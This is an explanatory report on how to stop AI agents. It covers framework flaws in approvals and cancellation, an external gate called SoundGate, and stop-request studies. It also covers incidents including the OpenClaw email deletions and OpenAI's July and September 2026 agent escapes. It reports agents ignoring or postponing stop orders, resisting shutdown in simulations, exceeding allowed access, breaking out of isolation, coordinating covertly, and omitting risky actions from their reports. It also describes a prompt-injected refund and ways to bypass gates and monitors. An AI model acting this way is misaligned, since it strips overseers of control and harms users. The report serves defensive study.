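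Timeouts fail for the same reason, but the frameworks handle them differently. OpenAI Agents SDK rejects a time limit on a tool it can't interrupt, which at least alerts the developer to the problem. CrewAI waits for the late tool to finish before it reports the timeout, so the action happens after the deadline but before the error message. LangGraph and Microsoft Agent Framework had no built-in limit for a whole run in the versions tested. Khan set a deadline in the surrounding program, so the late actions in those two frameworks show a weakness in a common workaround, not in a built-in feature.

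### What durable execution does and does not fix

These results might lead a developer to move the agent to Temporal or another durable execution system. Khan ran the same four tests on Temporal, with automatic retries turned off so that they could not cause repeats.

Temporal prevented the action from being repeated. Khan shut down the program after it had acted, while it was waiting for approval, then had a new worker replay the whole history. The action happened only once because Temporal reused the recorded result.

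The other three failures remained. A parallel action took place while the process was waiting for approval. A tool that never checked in with Temporal finished its work after the cancellation, but the same tool stopped cleanly when it did check in. A tool that overran its time limit also completed its action. Temporal's record of finished steps has no effect on a step that is still running in another thread. Temporal documents its cancellation as cooperative and does not claim that waiting in one branch pauses the others, so these results do not contradict its documentation.

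### How often models produce the risky plan

A parallel branch causes trouble only if both actions are requested at once. Khan tested how often models make such requests, using ten tasks written for the test. Each task had one risky tool and two harmless lookup tools, and each model attempted each task 100 times. GPT-4o called the risky tool alongside a lookup tool in 14% of the runs in which it used the risky tool, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so in 4%.

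How often a model produced the plan depended heavily on the task, and also on the service used to reach the model. GPT-4o produced the plan in 75 of 100 runs of a clean-up task but never in a transfer task, where Claude produced it in 34. Llama 3.3 70B almost never produced the plan through one service that resells access to models, but did so in 8% of runs through another. Its low rate through the first service had nothing to do with risk, although it had initially looked like caution. When Khan removed the risky tool, Llama still never combined the two harmless lookups through that service.

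Khan then ran live models in LangGraph on three tasks that tend to produce the plan. The risky action happened during the approval pause in 215 of 1,200 runs: 133 of 300 with GPT-4o, 56 with Llama, 26 with Claude and none with a DeepSeek model. GPT-4o had similar results in LlamaIndex Workflows (121 of 300) and LangGraph.js (143 of 300).

The plan that Khan counted combines a risky action with a harmless lookup. The live test used a fixed graph with the approval request on one branch and the risky action on the other. Most developers would put the approval before the risky action, and the random workflows suggest that the action would then wait and only the lookup would run. The 215 runs therefore show that a live model can trigger the fault when the approval is in the wrong place, but not that 18% of ordinary approvals fail.

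Khan found less risk in tasks that someone else had written. On τ-bench, a benchmark of simulated customer service for shops and airlines, GPT-4o and Claude usually looked up several things in parallel and then made changes one at a time. None of the 71 steps with a risky action also included a harmless lookup. GPT-4o asked for two changes at once in 9 of its 52 steps with a risky action, and Claude never did.

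Models may behave differently when a task calls for two separate changes. Khan gave GPT-4o five such tasks, such as releasing new code and telling the team. GPT-4o requested both changes at once in all 500 runs. The shop's restart and email are a task of this kind, and 60 of the 165 τ-bench tasks that Khan examined need at least two changes. However, GPT-4o dates from 2024, and current models may not behave the same way.

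An attacker can also encourage a model to plan this way. Khan hid an instruction to issue a refund in a customer's support ticket and gave the ticket to four models 100 times each. GPT-4o requested the refund alongside lookups in 95 runs, Llama in 19, Claude in 7 and a Gemini model in none. All 121 refunds went through while the run was paused for approval, though the refund was again on a branch parallel to the approval step.

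Khan also searched the frameworks' public bug trackers and found 13 reports of such failures: five about parallel approvals, six about repeated work and two about cancellation. None of the parallel-approval reports describes an action that took place while someone was deciding. The evidence for that failure so far comes from tests, though people may not notice when it happens.

### A gate outside the framework

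Khan's proposed repair is SoundGate, a separate program that every tool must consult before it acts. The tool sends SoundGate the number of the run, an idempotency key for the action and a note of whether the action needs approval. It goes ahead only if SoundGate answers "release". SoundGate follows four rules:

- It holds an action that needs approval until someone decides.
- It keeps refusing a rejected action, even if the tool asks again.
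- It releases an action with the same run and key only once.
- After someone cancels a run, it refuses everything else from that run and discards any action it was holding.

If the shop marks both the restart and the email as needing approval, SoundGate holds both, and neither happens if the engineer rejects them. If the engineer cancels the run instead and a leftover thread later tries to send the email, SoundGate refuses. The thread may keep running, but it can no longer reach the customers.

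Zhang, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Serving a Revisable World*, use the same order in NVIDIA software that runs language models. When a user interrupts an agent, their system first withdraws the old run's right to publish output, then winds down its work. Withdrawing the right is quick, while ending the work can take much longer, so this order gives the old run less time to publish an unwanted result.

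The first rule depends on how the shop labels its actions. If the shop marks the email as not needing approval, SoundGate releases it at once, even while the restart is waiting. In this respect SoundGate is no better than an approval step in the framework, but it has the advantage of applying the same rules to every branch, thread and framework.

The third rule can lose an action. If SoundGate releases the email and the tool crashes before sending it, SoundGate blocks the second attempt and the customer gets no email. For a payment, this is usually better than charging twice, but someone has to look for the missing action.

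With SoundGate, none of the 1,200 live runs acted during the pause, and the failures in the other tests disappeared on all six frameworks. Connecting SoundGate to a Python framework required a 22-line wrapper and a change to each tool that has side effects.

SoundGate adds little delay. A check from a Python program on the same computer took about 0.053 milliseconds when SoundGate kept its records in memory. A single check takes about 10 milliseconds if SoundGate saves each decision to disk before answering, which preserves the record of released actions after a crash. In that mode, it handled nearly 12,000 checks a second from 128 clients. Khan also added SoundGate to 20 τ-bench conversations and approved every change immediately. All 20 changes went through, with a typical delay of 1.1 milliseconds each. Twenty conversations are too few to tell whether a gate affects how often the agent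 succeeds.

### What the proofs cover

Khan's computer-checked proof shows that SoundGate's rules hold when requests arrive one at a time. Khan also used a program to try every possible order of events for four runs with three actions each. It covered about 75 million states and found no violation. Another proof extends the result to any number of runs and actions.

These three checks apply to a mathematical model of SoundGate. To test whether the real program matches the model, Khan gave both the same 12 million random operations, and their results never differed. Another tool ran the real code through every possible order of two competing threads in three small scenarios.

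Random testing found a bug in an early version of SoundGate. A tool could repeat its request for an action that was waiting for approval, this time marking it as needing none. SoundGate released the action but left the old request open, so a later approval released it a second time. The search through every order of events found another bug.

The proofs therefore give good reason to trust SoundGate's answers. They can't show that every tool asks for one.

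### Getting around the gate

SoundGate works only if no action can bypass it. With the 22-line wrapper alone, the developer has to remember to wrap every tool. Even if every tool is wrapped, an agent that can run commands can write its own script to contact the mail server, much as the forum user's Codex session wrote scripts that called OpenAI's paid API.

Khan wrote a program that searches code for unwrapped tools, but it can miss calls hidden in third-party software. A stronger method is to have the operating system block every route that bypasses SoundGate. Khan ran the five Python frameworks in a closed network where SoundGate was the only address they could reach. Wrapped tools worked as before, and unwrapped tools got an error when they tried to connect to the outside. A forgotten wrapper therefore shows up as a broken tool on its first use, whereas without the closed network it might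 go unnoticed until an unwanted email went out.

Even with the network closed, a tool could write to a shared file that another program acts on, so Khan added filters for files and for communication between programs on the same machine. All of these methods need Linux, and the shop would have to apply them to every process that runs a tool.

A process that can reach only SoundGate can't contact the mail server, even after SoundGate approves an email, so another program outside the closed network has to send it. This practical problem didn't arise in Khan's confined tests because their scripted actions needed no outside service.

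*Airlock* (Zhan, Forough and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for groups of agents in which a stop command can prevent an action. The agents never hold the passwords for the devices they control. Instead, a trusted program on each machine checks each action, records it and then operates the device. A stop command has to take the same lock as this check, so it takes effect either before or after the check, never during it. An agent can't bypass the check by writing its own script, because the script has no password. Airlock covers only the devices and messages that go through it, and a password left in a settings file would let an agent bypass it.

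Even when every tool checks with SoundGate before acting, there is a short gap between the permission and the action. If the engineer cancels the run during that gap, the email still goes out. The gap can be long when one tool call sends many emails, because a single permission would cover all 400. The shop could get one approval for the whole batch and then have the tool check with SoundGate before each email. At about a millisecond per check, this would add less than half a second in total.

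### Whether the frameworks promised any of this

In some cases, it is fair to object that Khan holds the frameworks to guarantees their developers never made. According to LangGraph's documentation, a resumed part restarts from its beginning. Under both the A2A and MCP protocols, a cancelled task may keep running.

The meaning of an approval pause is less clear. In *Interrupt parallel branch execution*, a thread on LangChain's forum, an answer explains that LangGraph's `interrupt()` command will "never abort a sibling branch". An answer in another thread, *How to partially stop the langgraph workflow*, says that the command "pauses a run" and that a run is LangGraph's unit of work. A reader of only the second answer could easily conclude that everything stops. The two answers are consistent because the run pauses once the current round is over, but the word "pause" doesn't make this delay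 or its consequences obvious.

The objection is weakest for cancellation. An engineer who sees "cancelled" may start a new run or tell customers that no email is coming. If the old run can still act, that status is misleading regardless of the documentation. Eino avoids this with an option to stop only after the current tool calls finish, which takes longer but makes the status accurate. CloudWeGo recommends this option when side effects have to be complete.

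Later versions of the frameworks appear to have many of the same limits. In November 2026, Zhan and colleagues compared the controls described in official documentation and released software. In LangGraph 1.2.16, a tool call may already have started when someone cancels the run. OpenAI Agents SDK 0.24.0 can interrupt asynchronous tools but not others. CrewAI 1.15.28 has no cancel command, though developers can add a check before each tool call. Zhan and colleagues did not repeat Khan's tests, so their comparison can't show whether a particular fault has been fixed.

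### Repairs in the framework or the outside service

Frameworks could fix much of this themselves. According to Khan, when an approval and another action fall in the same round, a framework can delay the other action until someone answers, let it through, or check every action against a central record of decisions. Delaying the action makes the agent slower but needs no extra program. SoundGate uses the central record, and Khan accepts that a framework could build that in.

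Khan prefers an outside gate because a company may use several frameworks and can't wait for each to change. That is a good reason for a large company. A company with one agent could instead allow only one change per step and require approval before each risky action. This would prevent the parallel email but wouldn't stop a tool that keeps running after a cancellation.

The services that receive an agent's requests are better placed to prevent repeated actions. Li (2026), in *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, tested nine models in 25,930 simulated tasks in which requests timed out, arrived late or went through twice. The strongest models almost never repeated an action if they could check whether the first attempt had worked. But when the first request was still on its way, they checked, found nothing and tried again, duplicating the action in 56% of cases. When every service accepted idempotency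 keys, the overall rate of duplicates fell from 28% to 4%. The framework made little difference.

A mail service that accepts keys also prevents the missing email that SoundGate's third rule can cause. But the service has no record of an engineer rejecting the email or cancelling the run, so keys are enough only for the third promise. If a service doesn't accept keys, even the third promise requires a gate or some other record.

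Another option is compensation, or reversing an action after it has happened. For example, the shop can refund a customer it charged twice. This is useful when a mistake is easy to correct and waiting for approval would be disruptive. Li still counts a refunded double charge as a duplicate, because the customer paid twice before getting the refund. The shop can't unsend the email about the checkout, so at best it can send 400 corrections.

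## Whether the model itself obeys a stop

A gate like SoundGate blocks an email no matter what the model does. But most people who want to stop an agent type "stop" into the chat. The software may recognise the word and end the run. Otherwise, it adds the message to the model's context as ordinary text, and the run ends only if the model then stops requesting tool calls.

### An agent that kept deleting email

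In February 2026, Summer Yue, Meta's director of alignment (the work of making AI systems do what people intend), had an agent go through her email. The agent ran on OpenClaw, a program that lets people direct an agent on their own computer from a messaging app. Yue told it to suggest what to archive or delete and to wait for her approval before acting. According to her posts, quoted in Willison (2026), this approach had worked well on a small test inbox.

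The agent started deleting emails from Yue's real inbox. A screenshot shows her asking at 6:00 p.m. what it was doing, then writing "Do not do that" at 6:01, "Stop don't do anything" at 6:02 and "STOP OPENCLAW" at 6:03. The agent kept issuing commands, one of them with the comment "Keep looping until we clear everything old". Yue couldn't stop it from her phone and had to run to her Mac mini. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* reports that the agent deleted hundreds of emails. Fortune (2026) reports that a speaker at a trade fair said it had deleted the entire inbox, but the commands in the screenshot mention a list of emails to keep.

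According to Yue, the real inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, another name for context compression, and the summary left out her instruction to wait. That explains why the deletions started but not what happened after 6:01, because by then she had given the agent new instructions.

Her messages probably failed for a different reason. OpenClaw seems to have passed them to the model as ordinary text. Readers told Yue that OpenClaw's own code acts on a plain "stop", according to Tom's Hardware, but none of her messages was just that word. A version numbered 24 February, the day after Willison's post, added more phrases that end a run, including "stop openclaw" and "do not do that", according to the release notes from OpenClaw (2026). OpenClaw's *FAQ* now lists all three of Yue's phrases. The notes don't mention Yue, so connecting the change to her messages is a guess. The screenshot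 doesn't show whether the model read her messages and carried on, or whether they were still waiting for a command to finish.

By default, messages that aren't on the list still go to the model the next time the program calls it. A user can change this setting so that every new message ends the current run and starts another. Ending a run may leave background programs running. According to the FAQ, the user can stop these by asking the agent to kill them.

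A list of stop phrases will always miss some of the ways people tell an agent to stop. OpenClaw's list doesn't include "Stop deleting my email". If the program instead reacted to any message containing "stop", the shop's agent would quit when the engineer wrote "don't stop until checkout works". A stop button avoids this problem if it appears on the phone as well as on the computer.

### Rules that drop out of the summary

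Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) recreated the first half of Yue's case in *Lost in Context Compaction*. They asked an agent based on gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, to review an inbox and suggest deletions under the rule "don't act until I tell you to." Once the context passed 100,000 tokens, the program compressed it. The agent then received a scripted message, such as "continue," that did not give it permission to delete anything.

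The agent deleted nothing before compression in any of the 100 sessions, but it deleted emails afterwards in 30. In 75 sessions the summary left out the rule, and the agent deleted emails in 28 of them (about 37%). It did so in 2 of the 25 sessions (8%) where the summary kept the rule.

Repeating the rule in the first message after compression cut the number of sessions with deletions from 30 to 13. The remaining deletions may have happened because a summary can also change the task. In one session, the summary described the job as deleting promotional emails and spam, when the user had asked only for suggestions.

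Wang and colleagues then tested 15 such rules in long chats, tool-using sessions and research tasks, with several programs for compressing the context. On average, only 17% of the rules survived. In one set of sessions, about 90% survived when the context was 10,000 tokens long, but the share fell as the context grew. This may be why Yue saw no sign of the problem with a small inbox.

Ordinary tests of agents can miss the problem because the agent still finishes its task. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (2026) found that task scores barely changed when the program compressed the context more often. But in recorded sessions with real users, compression dropped instructions about how to work and what to leave alone six times as often as descriptions of what to build.

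The best remedy Wang and colleagues found was to copy the user's rules into a separate list and attach it to every summary. More than 90% of the rules then survived, and the model followed them in 93% to 96% of tests. Those tests were mostly multiple-choice questions about what to do next, which are easier than managing a live inbox.

Subagents can lose their instructions too. In *How Do Practitioners Build SE Agents?* (2026), a study of people who develop software-engineering agents, an interviewee describes an agent that started several thousand subagents. The subagents' contexts overflowed, and they "forgot all the instructions" and deleted the user's home directory. This is one person's recollection, but the study sensibly concludes from it that developers should enforce high-risk rules in the software, where summarizing the context can't remove them.

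### 63,000 requests to stop

A model may see a request to stop and still not obey it. In *ShutdownMod*, Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026) tested what models do when such a request is certain to reach them. They cut off recorded runs at random points, inserted a request and recorded what the model did next. The runs came from two benchmarks, SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench 2, and from the developer sessions in *SWE-chat*. They tested seven models on 50 tasks from each source, with six versions of the request at ten points in the run, for a total of 63,000 tests.

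The requests ranged from "Stop now, please" to a notice that the agent had used 95% of its token budget and must end at once. The model could stop, postpone or refuse. Before deciding, it could have the software check the request's digital signature, which showed whether the request came from the trusted operator.

The models stopped about 98% of the time. They failed to stop in 0.8% of tests on SWE-bench, 3.6% on Terminal-Bench and 1.4% on the developer sessions. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Fable 5 had failure rates of at most 0.3% on all three. Qwen 3.8 27B, a small open model, did worst, failing to stop in 11.7% of tests on Terminal-Bench.

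The results were much worse in a smaller experiment without signatures, where the request arrived as plain text, as it does in most chats. The table shows the Terminal-Bench results. The last column is from a further test, in which the agent was supposed to ignore a false halt order contained in a file or query result it read during its task.

| Model | Did not stop, signature available | Did not stop, no signature | Obeyed a false order |
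|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 of 32 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 6.7% | 5 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 29.1% | 5 of 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 of 32 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 of 32 |
| Fable 5 | 0.0% | 23.0% | 1 of 32 |

Without signatures, a model that obeys nearly every stop request is often easy for a stranger to stop. Gemini ignored only 4% of the real requests but obeyed 26 of the 32 false ones. Fable 5 ignored almost all the false requests, but also 23% of the real ones. An agent like Gemini might abandon a repair because of a sentence in a customer's complaint, while one like Fable 5 might dismiss the engineer's message as a trick.

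In 61% of the failures on the developer sessions, the model verified the signature and still didn't stop. Kimi confirmed one request and then postponed stopping because its fix was "complete and unsubmitted". When told that its token budget was nearly gone, it wrote that it needed to "quickly apply the fix before running out of budget". If its stated reasons are accurate, a budget warning can make an agent rush to complete its work when it should stop. In 18.5% of the failures on the developer sessions, the model agreed to stop but chose the wrong command, so not every failure was resistance.

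Even a low failure rate matters when there are many agents. Suppose the shop sends a stop message to a tree of 85 agents and each ignores it with a probability of 2%, independently of the others. The chance that at least one keeps working is

1 − 0.98^85 ≈ 82%

At 0.3% per agent, it is still about 23%. Agents that use the same model and read similar text would probably fail together more often than this calculation assumes, so most messages would stop every agent, but a few would fail to stop many of them.

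ShutdownMod measures a model's next response, not a complete shutdown. The software blocked any further commands, so an agent that said it would stop could not change course later. An agent also could not interfere with the stop itself, as it could in earlier simulations by Palisade Research. The Center for AI Safety reports that most of the agents in those simulations tried to cancel a shutdown in some trials, even though their instructions told them to comply.

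Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test. Biyani and colleagues had two other models estimate the probability that each conversation was an evaluation. The average estimate was about 0.95 or higher for the two benchmarks and 0.79 for the developer sessions, close to the 0.81 the same judges gave a set of real conversations. The developer sessions are therefore the best guide of the three to ordinary use. All three sources involve software work, so they provide little evidence about agents that handle email or payments.

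### When nobody tells the agent to stop

An agent also needs to stop without being asked when it can't finish its task properly. In *Agent Meltdowns*, Jha, Triedman and colleagues (2026) gave agents simple tasks, such as summarising a file, and made something go wrong without using an attacker or trick instructions. The file might be missing, the agent might lack permission to read it, or a website might reject the agent's request.

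Of 2,000 runs with such errors, 1,297 (65%) included at least one action that the researchers rated medium or high risk. Agents searched through unrelated files, disclosed private information, weakened security settings and emailed strangers. One agent was asked to analyse a dataset that a website would not release. It found the site owner's address, sent an unrequested email and kept looking until its time ran out. Agents left about half of the risky behaviour out of their final reports.

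The researchers sorted the behaviour into 13 types. Their chart shows harmful behaviour in 164 of 208 combinations of model, software and type, or 79%. The text gives 173 of 221, apparently because it counts one more pairing of model and software. A combination counts even if the behaviour occurred in only one run, so the figure shows how widespread the problem is, not how often it happens.

The 65% isn't a rate for ordinary use either. The researchers chose the error that each of those runs hit, many of the tasks were impossible to complete as requested, and some of the agents had full access to the computer. In 406 successful runs without errors, the same grading method found only one medium-risk action and none of high risk. The errors therefore caused the difference, and real systems produce errors all the time. If the shop's agent lacks permission to read the payment log, it should report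 that and stop, but these results suggest that it may well look for another way in.

A language model did most of the grading. In a sample, 96.5% of its labels matched those of human experts. But a second model's judgment of whether a run contained risky behaviour matched the first's only 82% of the time.

Newer models were not safer, and five of the 13 types became more common with each release from GPT-4o to GPT-5, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. Having a model reason for longer didn't make it safer either. Skill and ingenuity help a model do all five, which include searching beyond the task and getting round blocked access.

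Runs with risky behaviour were longer on average than other runs with errors, which suggests that a step cap might help. Jha and colleagues tried this in a preliminary analysis and found that a cap prevented the behaviour only when it also greatly reduced the number of tasks completed.

Such behaviour also happens outside experiments. *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a catalogue by METR, which evaluates AI systems, lists 44 cases in which agents acted clearly against their users' intentions. Like Khan's catalogue of overspending, it doesn't count the runs that went well.

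### Training agents not to give up

These agents are useful partly because they keep trying when something fails, but that habit also makes them hard to stop. If the first log query fails, the shop's agent should try again or look at a different log. Training that rewards finished tasks favours whatever gets past obstacles, and a run that stops to ask for help may earn no reward. Unless training also penalises overstepping limits, it doesn't teach the model to treat a refused permission differently from a failed query.

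OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes this problem in a model trained to work alone for very long periods, which had disproved a well-known conjecture in geometry. Earlier models usually stopped and returned to the user when they met a restriction, but this one often kept looking for a way around it. In one case, its user told it to post its results only to Slack, but it followed a public project's instructions to submit them there. OpenAI quickly closed the submission, but other participants had already seen it and used its method in their own entries.

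OpenAI's existing tests had not caught this behaviour, so the company paused internal use of the model. It built new tests from the incidents and trained the model to remember instructions better over long runs. OpenAI says the model then followed its instructions for longer. The company also added a monitor that reads the whole record of a session, because steps that each look harmless can add up to something nobody would approve. If the monitor finds signs that the model is bypassing a restriction, it can pause the session and alert the user, who decides whether the work should continue.

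Pausing first and asking afterwards removes most of the delay in the earlier shop example, where the engineer took ten minutes to wake up and press stop. But too many false alarms would make the model useless for overnight work, and OpenAI says it has been reducing unnecessary interruptions since the first version.

To test the safeguards, OpenAI replayed a small set of sessions in which the model had misbehaved. The monitor caught "considerably more" of the bad actions than before, and the company rated those it missed as low in severity. One of the missed actions was a command to kill every process the model had permission to kill, which failed only because it timed out. OpenAI then restored limited access, and several weeks later had seen no serious attempt to get round the safeguards. It gives no figures for any of this, and replaying known incidents can't show how well the monitor catches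 new kinds of misbehaviour.

On his blog thezvi, Zvi Mowshowitz praises OpenAI for pausing the model and publishing the account, but objects that the safeguards mostly catch bad attempts and do little to stop the model from making them. He also doubts that the model had simply forgotten its instructions. The objection is fair, because better memory helps a model that has lost track of a rule, like the agent in Yue's inbox, but not one that remembers the rule and puts the task first, as Kimi did after verifying the request to stop.

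The software around a model can also make it continue after it has decided to stop. In a small test of Claude Code by Jha and colleagues, an agent failed to download a file, worked out that the network was blocking it and rightly stopped. Claude Code's goal mode then automatically prompted the agent to continue. The agent got round the block and kept searching for a file that had never existed.

### Making a request more likely to work

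Clear instructions can help an agent finish on time. *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* reports that a code-exploration subagent kept rereading the same files until the developers added explicit stopping conditions to its prompt, but gives no figures.

The wording of a stop request also affects whether models obey it. In the ShutdownMod tests without signatures, models failed to stop after 31.1% of the token-budget warnings on Terminal-Bench, but after only 3.1% of the messages saying that a human overseer had ordered an emergency halt. Both messages told the agent to stop immediately. A program that has to end a run for lack of money would therefore do better to say that a person ordered the stop, if that is true, than to mention the budget.

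Signatures gave the largest measured improvement for most models, and they also protect against false orders. But they didn't help DeepSeek on Terminal-Bench, and few chat programs offer them. Biyani and colleagues reminded the models in every request that they could check the signature, so signatures may help less in a system that leaves out the reminder.

A message is still worth sending before a forced stop, because it gives the agent a chance to restart a service it has shut down. The shop could give the agent two minutes and let it use only the restart command.

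## Halting many agents at once: company controls and legal duties

To stop a single faulty run, an engineer has to know which one it is. If a shop has 60 agents running and customers start complaining about strange emails, it may be quicker to stop a whole group of agents and then look for the faulty one. Stopping a larger group requires less knowledge of where the fault is, but it interrupts more useful work.

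### From one run to a whole organisation

| What the engineer halts | What may keep going | What stops by mistake |
|---|---|---|
| One run and its subagents | Investigations that an alert started separately | Sound work by some of the subagents |
| Everything one user started | The same task under another account | The user's other jobs, such as the monthly accounts |
| Every agent that uses one model | The same task on another model | The chatbot that answers customers, if it uses that model |
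| Every program that uses one credential (a password or access key) | Agents that hold a different key | Ordinary software that shares the key |
| All the organisation's agents | Work on machines the organisation doesn't control | Everything useful the agents were doing |

How widely a company should halt its agents depends on the suspected cause. If a task is badly worded, the company should halt that one run. If an account is stolen, it should halt all of that user's agents and revoke the user's credentials. If a new model misbehaves in many places, the company should halt the model, as OpenAI did when it paused internal access to its long-running model.

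If nobody knows the cause, the shop can halt all the agents and restart them in groups. Restarting half of the suspects at a time would find one faulty agent among 60 in about six rounds. Because the faulty agent would be running in some of those rounds, the shop should restart the agents without permission to send emails or change anything.

### The steps of a central halt

Suppose the shop decides to halt all its agents at 2:20 a.m. A complete halt has seven steps:

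1. Refuse new starts, including those from alerts and schedules, so that the number of runs can't grow.
2. Find every run. The register lists the agents that started through the official tool. Cloud accounts and the model provider's usage records may show others.
3. Stop model output. The program that passes requests to the model refuses any request from a halted run, so the agent can't choose another action.
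4. Revoke the agents' credentials, so that anything still running loses access to the shop's email, databases and cloud accounts.
5. Stop the scripts, scheduled jobs and rented machines that the agents started.
6. Preserve the logs, checkpoints and disks.
7. Decide what may resume, and who can approve it.

The sixth step has to begin before anyone deletes a machine in the fifth step. The shop can usually switch off a rented machine and keep its disk, but it loses whatever was in memory.

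Revoking credentials can get in the way of repairs. If an agent loses access after stopping a payment service but before restarting it, an engineer needs a separate account to restart it. The system that carries out the halt also needs credentials that no agent can reach, or a misbehaving agent could switch it off.

Another company may be running some of a developer's agents. In August 2026 Meta disclosed that a model it was developing had hacked an outside system because an independent testing company had set up a test incorrectly, according to *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (2026), an article on the website of US Representative Ted Lieu. A stop switch inside Meta might not have stopped that test, so a company also needs to be able to tell its contractors to stop.

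### OpenAI's incident of July 2026

In July 2026, agents in OpenAI's internal security evaluations got past the controls that isolated them from the internet and broke into systems at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and at other companies. The agents had regained internet access by 8 July, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), but the alert that led OpenAI to uncover the activity came on 19 July.

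Hugging Face had publicly reported an intrusion on 16 July, three days before that alert. OpenAI linked the two on 20 July and then notified Hugging Face, which suggests that Hugging Face hadn't known whose agents they were. An outside victim may notice a runaway agent before its owner does, but can't ask the owner to stop it if the victim doesn't know who the owner is.

Cancelling one run and its subagents would not have been enough to stop the intrusion. The agents came from runs that OpenAI had meant to keep separate, and they had found a way to exchange messages, so a record of which agents started which would not have linked them. Halting one model would also have missed some agents. An unreleased research model was responsible for most of the intrusion, but agents based on GPT-5.6 Sol also took part.

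OpenAI first stopped the active runs of the evaluation. It also paused its most capable models in research clusters wherever a run could execute code or use tools with internet access, according to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). It quarantined the research model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model.

An earlier response had been too narrow because it repaired an outage but left the agents able to cause another. On 4 July, heavy agent activity knocked out an internal service that many runs shared. The security team removed exposed credentials and rebuilt the service, and the evaluations resumed. Agents had internet access again by 8 July, the day OpenAI's timeline gives for the completed rebuild. In late May, one of OpenAI's teams had seen an agent exchanging messages and using the internet, but the leaders of the July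 response did not know how significant this was.

The rebuild also erased the agents' messages from the service. OpenAI's later timeline includes messages from as early as 12 May, so other records must have survived. A company that keeps its only copy of the evidence on the machine it is rebuilding would lose that evidence.

OpenAI has since promised clearer rules about who can stop a run and who can approve restarting it. During the incident, one agent paused because it doubted that an action was authorised, but it continued after another agent posted "GO". Permission to resume therefore has to come through a channel that agents can't write to.

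### The pauses of August and September

On 18 August, OpenAI announced that it had paused reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run remained on hold. Smaller training runs, evaluations and work on customer products continued, according to Fortune (2026).

OpenAI checked each type of work separately before letting it resume. It gave priority to safety research, which the halt had also interrupted. It also introduced a rule that staff are expected to pause the activity behind a most-serious alert if they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. Without such a rule, a team that is unsure about an alert is likely to keep investigating while the agent keeps working.

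A second incident followed on 20 September, when an agent in training reached a chatbot on the public internet. *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online* (Stan, 2026) reports that OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert about 12 minutes after the agent first got a query through. Someone on the staff acknowledged the alert within another three minutes. An automatic stop should have ended the run but failed, and staff needed roughly two and a half hours from the alert to shut it down by hand.

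OpenAI then paused training, testing and tool use for its most capable models, and said it would not resume training the model involved. Kahn (2026) reports in *OpenAI pauses training a second time* that the security upgrades OpenAI made after July had proved insufficient. Detection was the longest of the four delays in stopping the July incident, but in September it took minutes and nearly all the delay came afterwards.

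*Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which OpenAI published on 28 September, argues that a company should have to document the safety of any frontier training run before continuing it. Ideally the document would be a safety case, a structured, evidence-based argument like those used in aviation and nuclear power. OpenAI calls this an aspiration and acknowledges that being as rigorous about AI is hard, because new abilities can emerge with each generation of models.

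### Stopping model output within 35 seconds

OpenAI's *Control Room* introduces a central system for halting research jobs, which the company had in place by November. *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, explains how it works. A monitor that finds a problem sends the job's identifier to Control Room, which marks the job as stopped. The next time the job requests output from a model, the software that runs the model checks the job's permission and refuses the request.

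The job may take up to 35 seconds to lose all access because part of the permission check relies on a cache, which stores recent results so that the software doesn't have to check with Control Room every time. A stored approval can remain in use briefly after the permission has been withdrawn. OpenAI is working to shorten the delay and wants the stop to be immediate.

Control Room fails closed. If it breaks down, or if someone switches it off or tampers with it, the software refuses all requests from the jobs it covers until it is working again. An agent therefore can't escape a halt by disabling Control Room. But an ordinary fault in Control Room can interrupt all of OpenAI's frontier research.

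The July intrusion took 11 days to detect, from 8 to 19 July, which is about 27,000 times as long as 35 seconds. In September, a stop that took effect 35 seconds after a staff member acknowledged the alert would have ended the agent's access after about 16 minutes instead of about 162.

The people who respond to an alert may still take much longer than Control Room. OpenAI said in August that it aimed to issue alerts within 30 minutes of its monitoring detecting a problem. If staff use the full 30 minutes to check a serious alert, the process takes just over an hour, of which Control Room's 35 seconds are about 1%. Automatic stops avoid most of that delay. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, describes safeguards from training to release. The Japanese news site 日本時事新聞 reports in *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026) that these now include automatically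 stopping a training job if monitoring detects that the model has reached the internet. The September run was also supposed to stop automatically, so the new mechanism needs regular tests.

A fast stop also doesn't help when nobody is monitoring the run. OpenAI already had monitors that read models' reasoning, but it had not applied them to the evaluations behind the July incident. It estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. The estimate is encouraging but weak evidence, because OpenAI had used what it learned from the incident to make the monitor better at catching this behaviour.

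### What stopping the output leaves running

An agent can't choose a new action without model output, but actions it has already started can continue. Someone has to stop its scripts, scheduled jobs and rented machines separately, as they would after killing a single run.

In July, agents using OpenAI's models ran code on Hugging Face's servers and obtained some of its credentials. Stopping the models could not by itself end code already running there or invalidate the credentials. Only Hugging Face could do that, so a central halt should include warning any outsiders the agents may have affected.

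Control Room covers OpenAI's research systems. 凤凰网 reports that the company's public services have separate ways to withdraw a model and respond to emergencies. OpenAI expects many other models, including open-source ones, to reach similar capabilities soon. A developer can't halt copies of a model that other people have downloaded.

### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

Companies had trouble stopping their own software long before AI agents. On 1 August 2012, the US stockbroker Knight Capital lost more than $460 million when a software fault sent orders to the stock market for 45 minutes. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) described the failure in a 2013 order against the firm.

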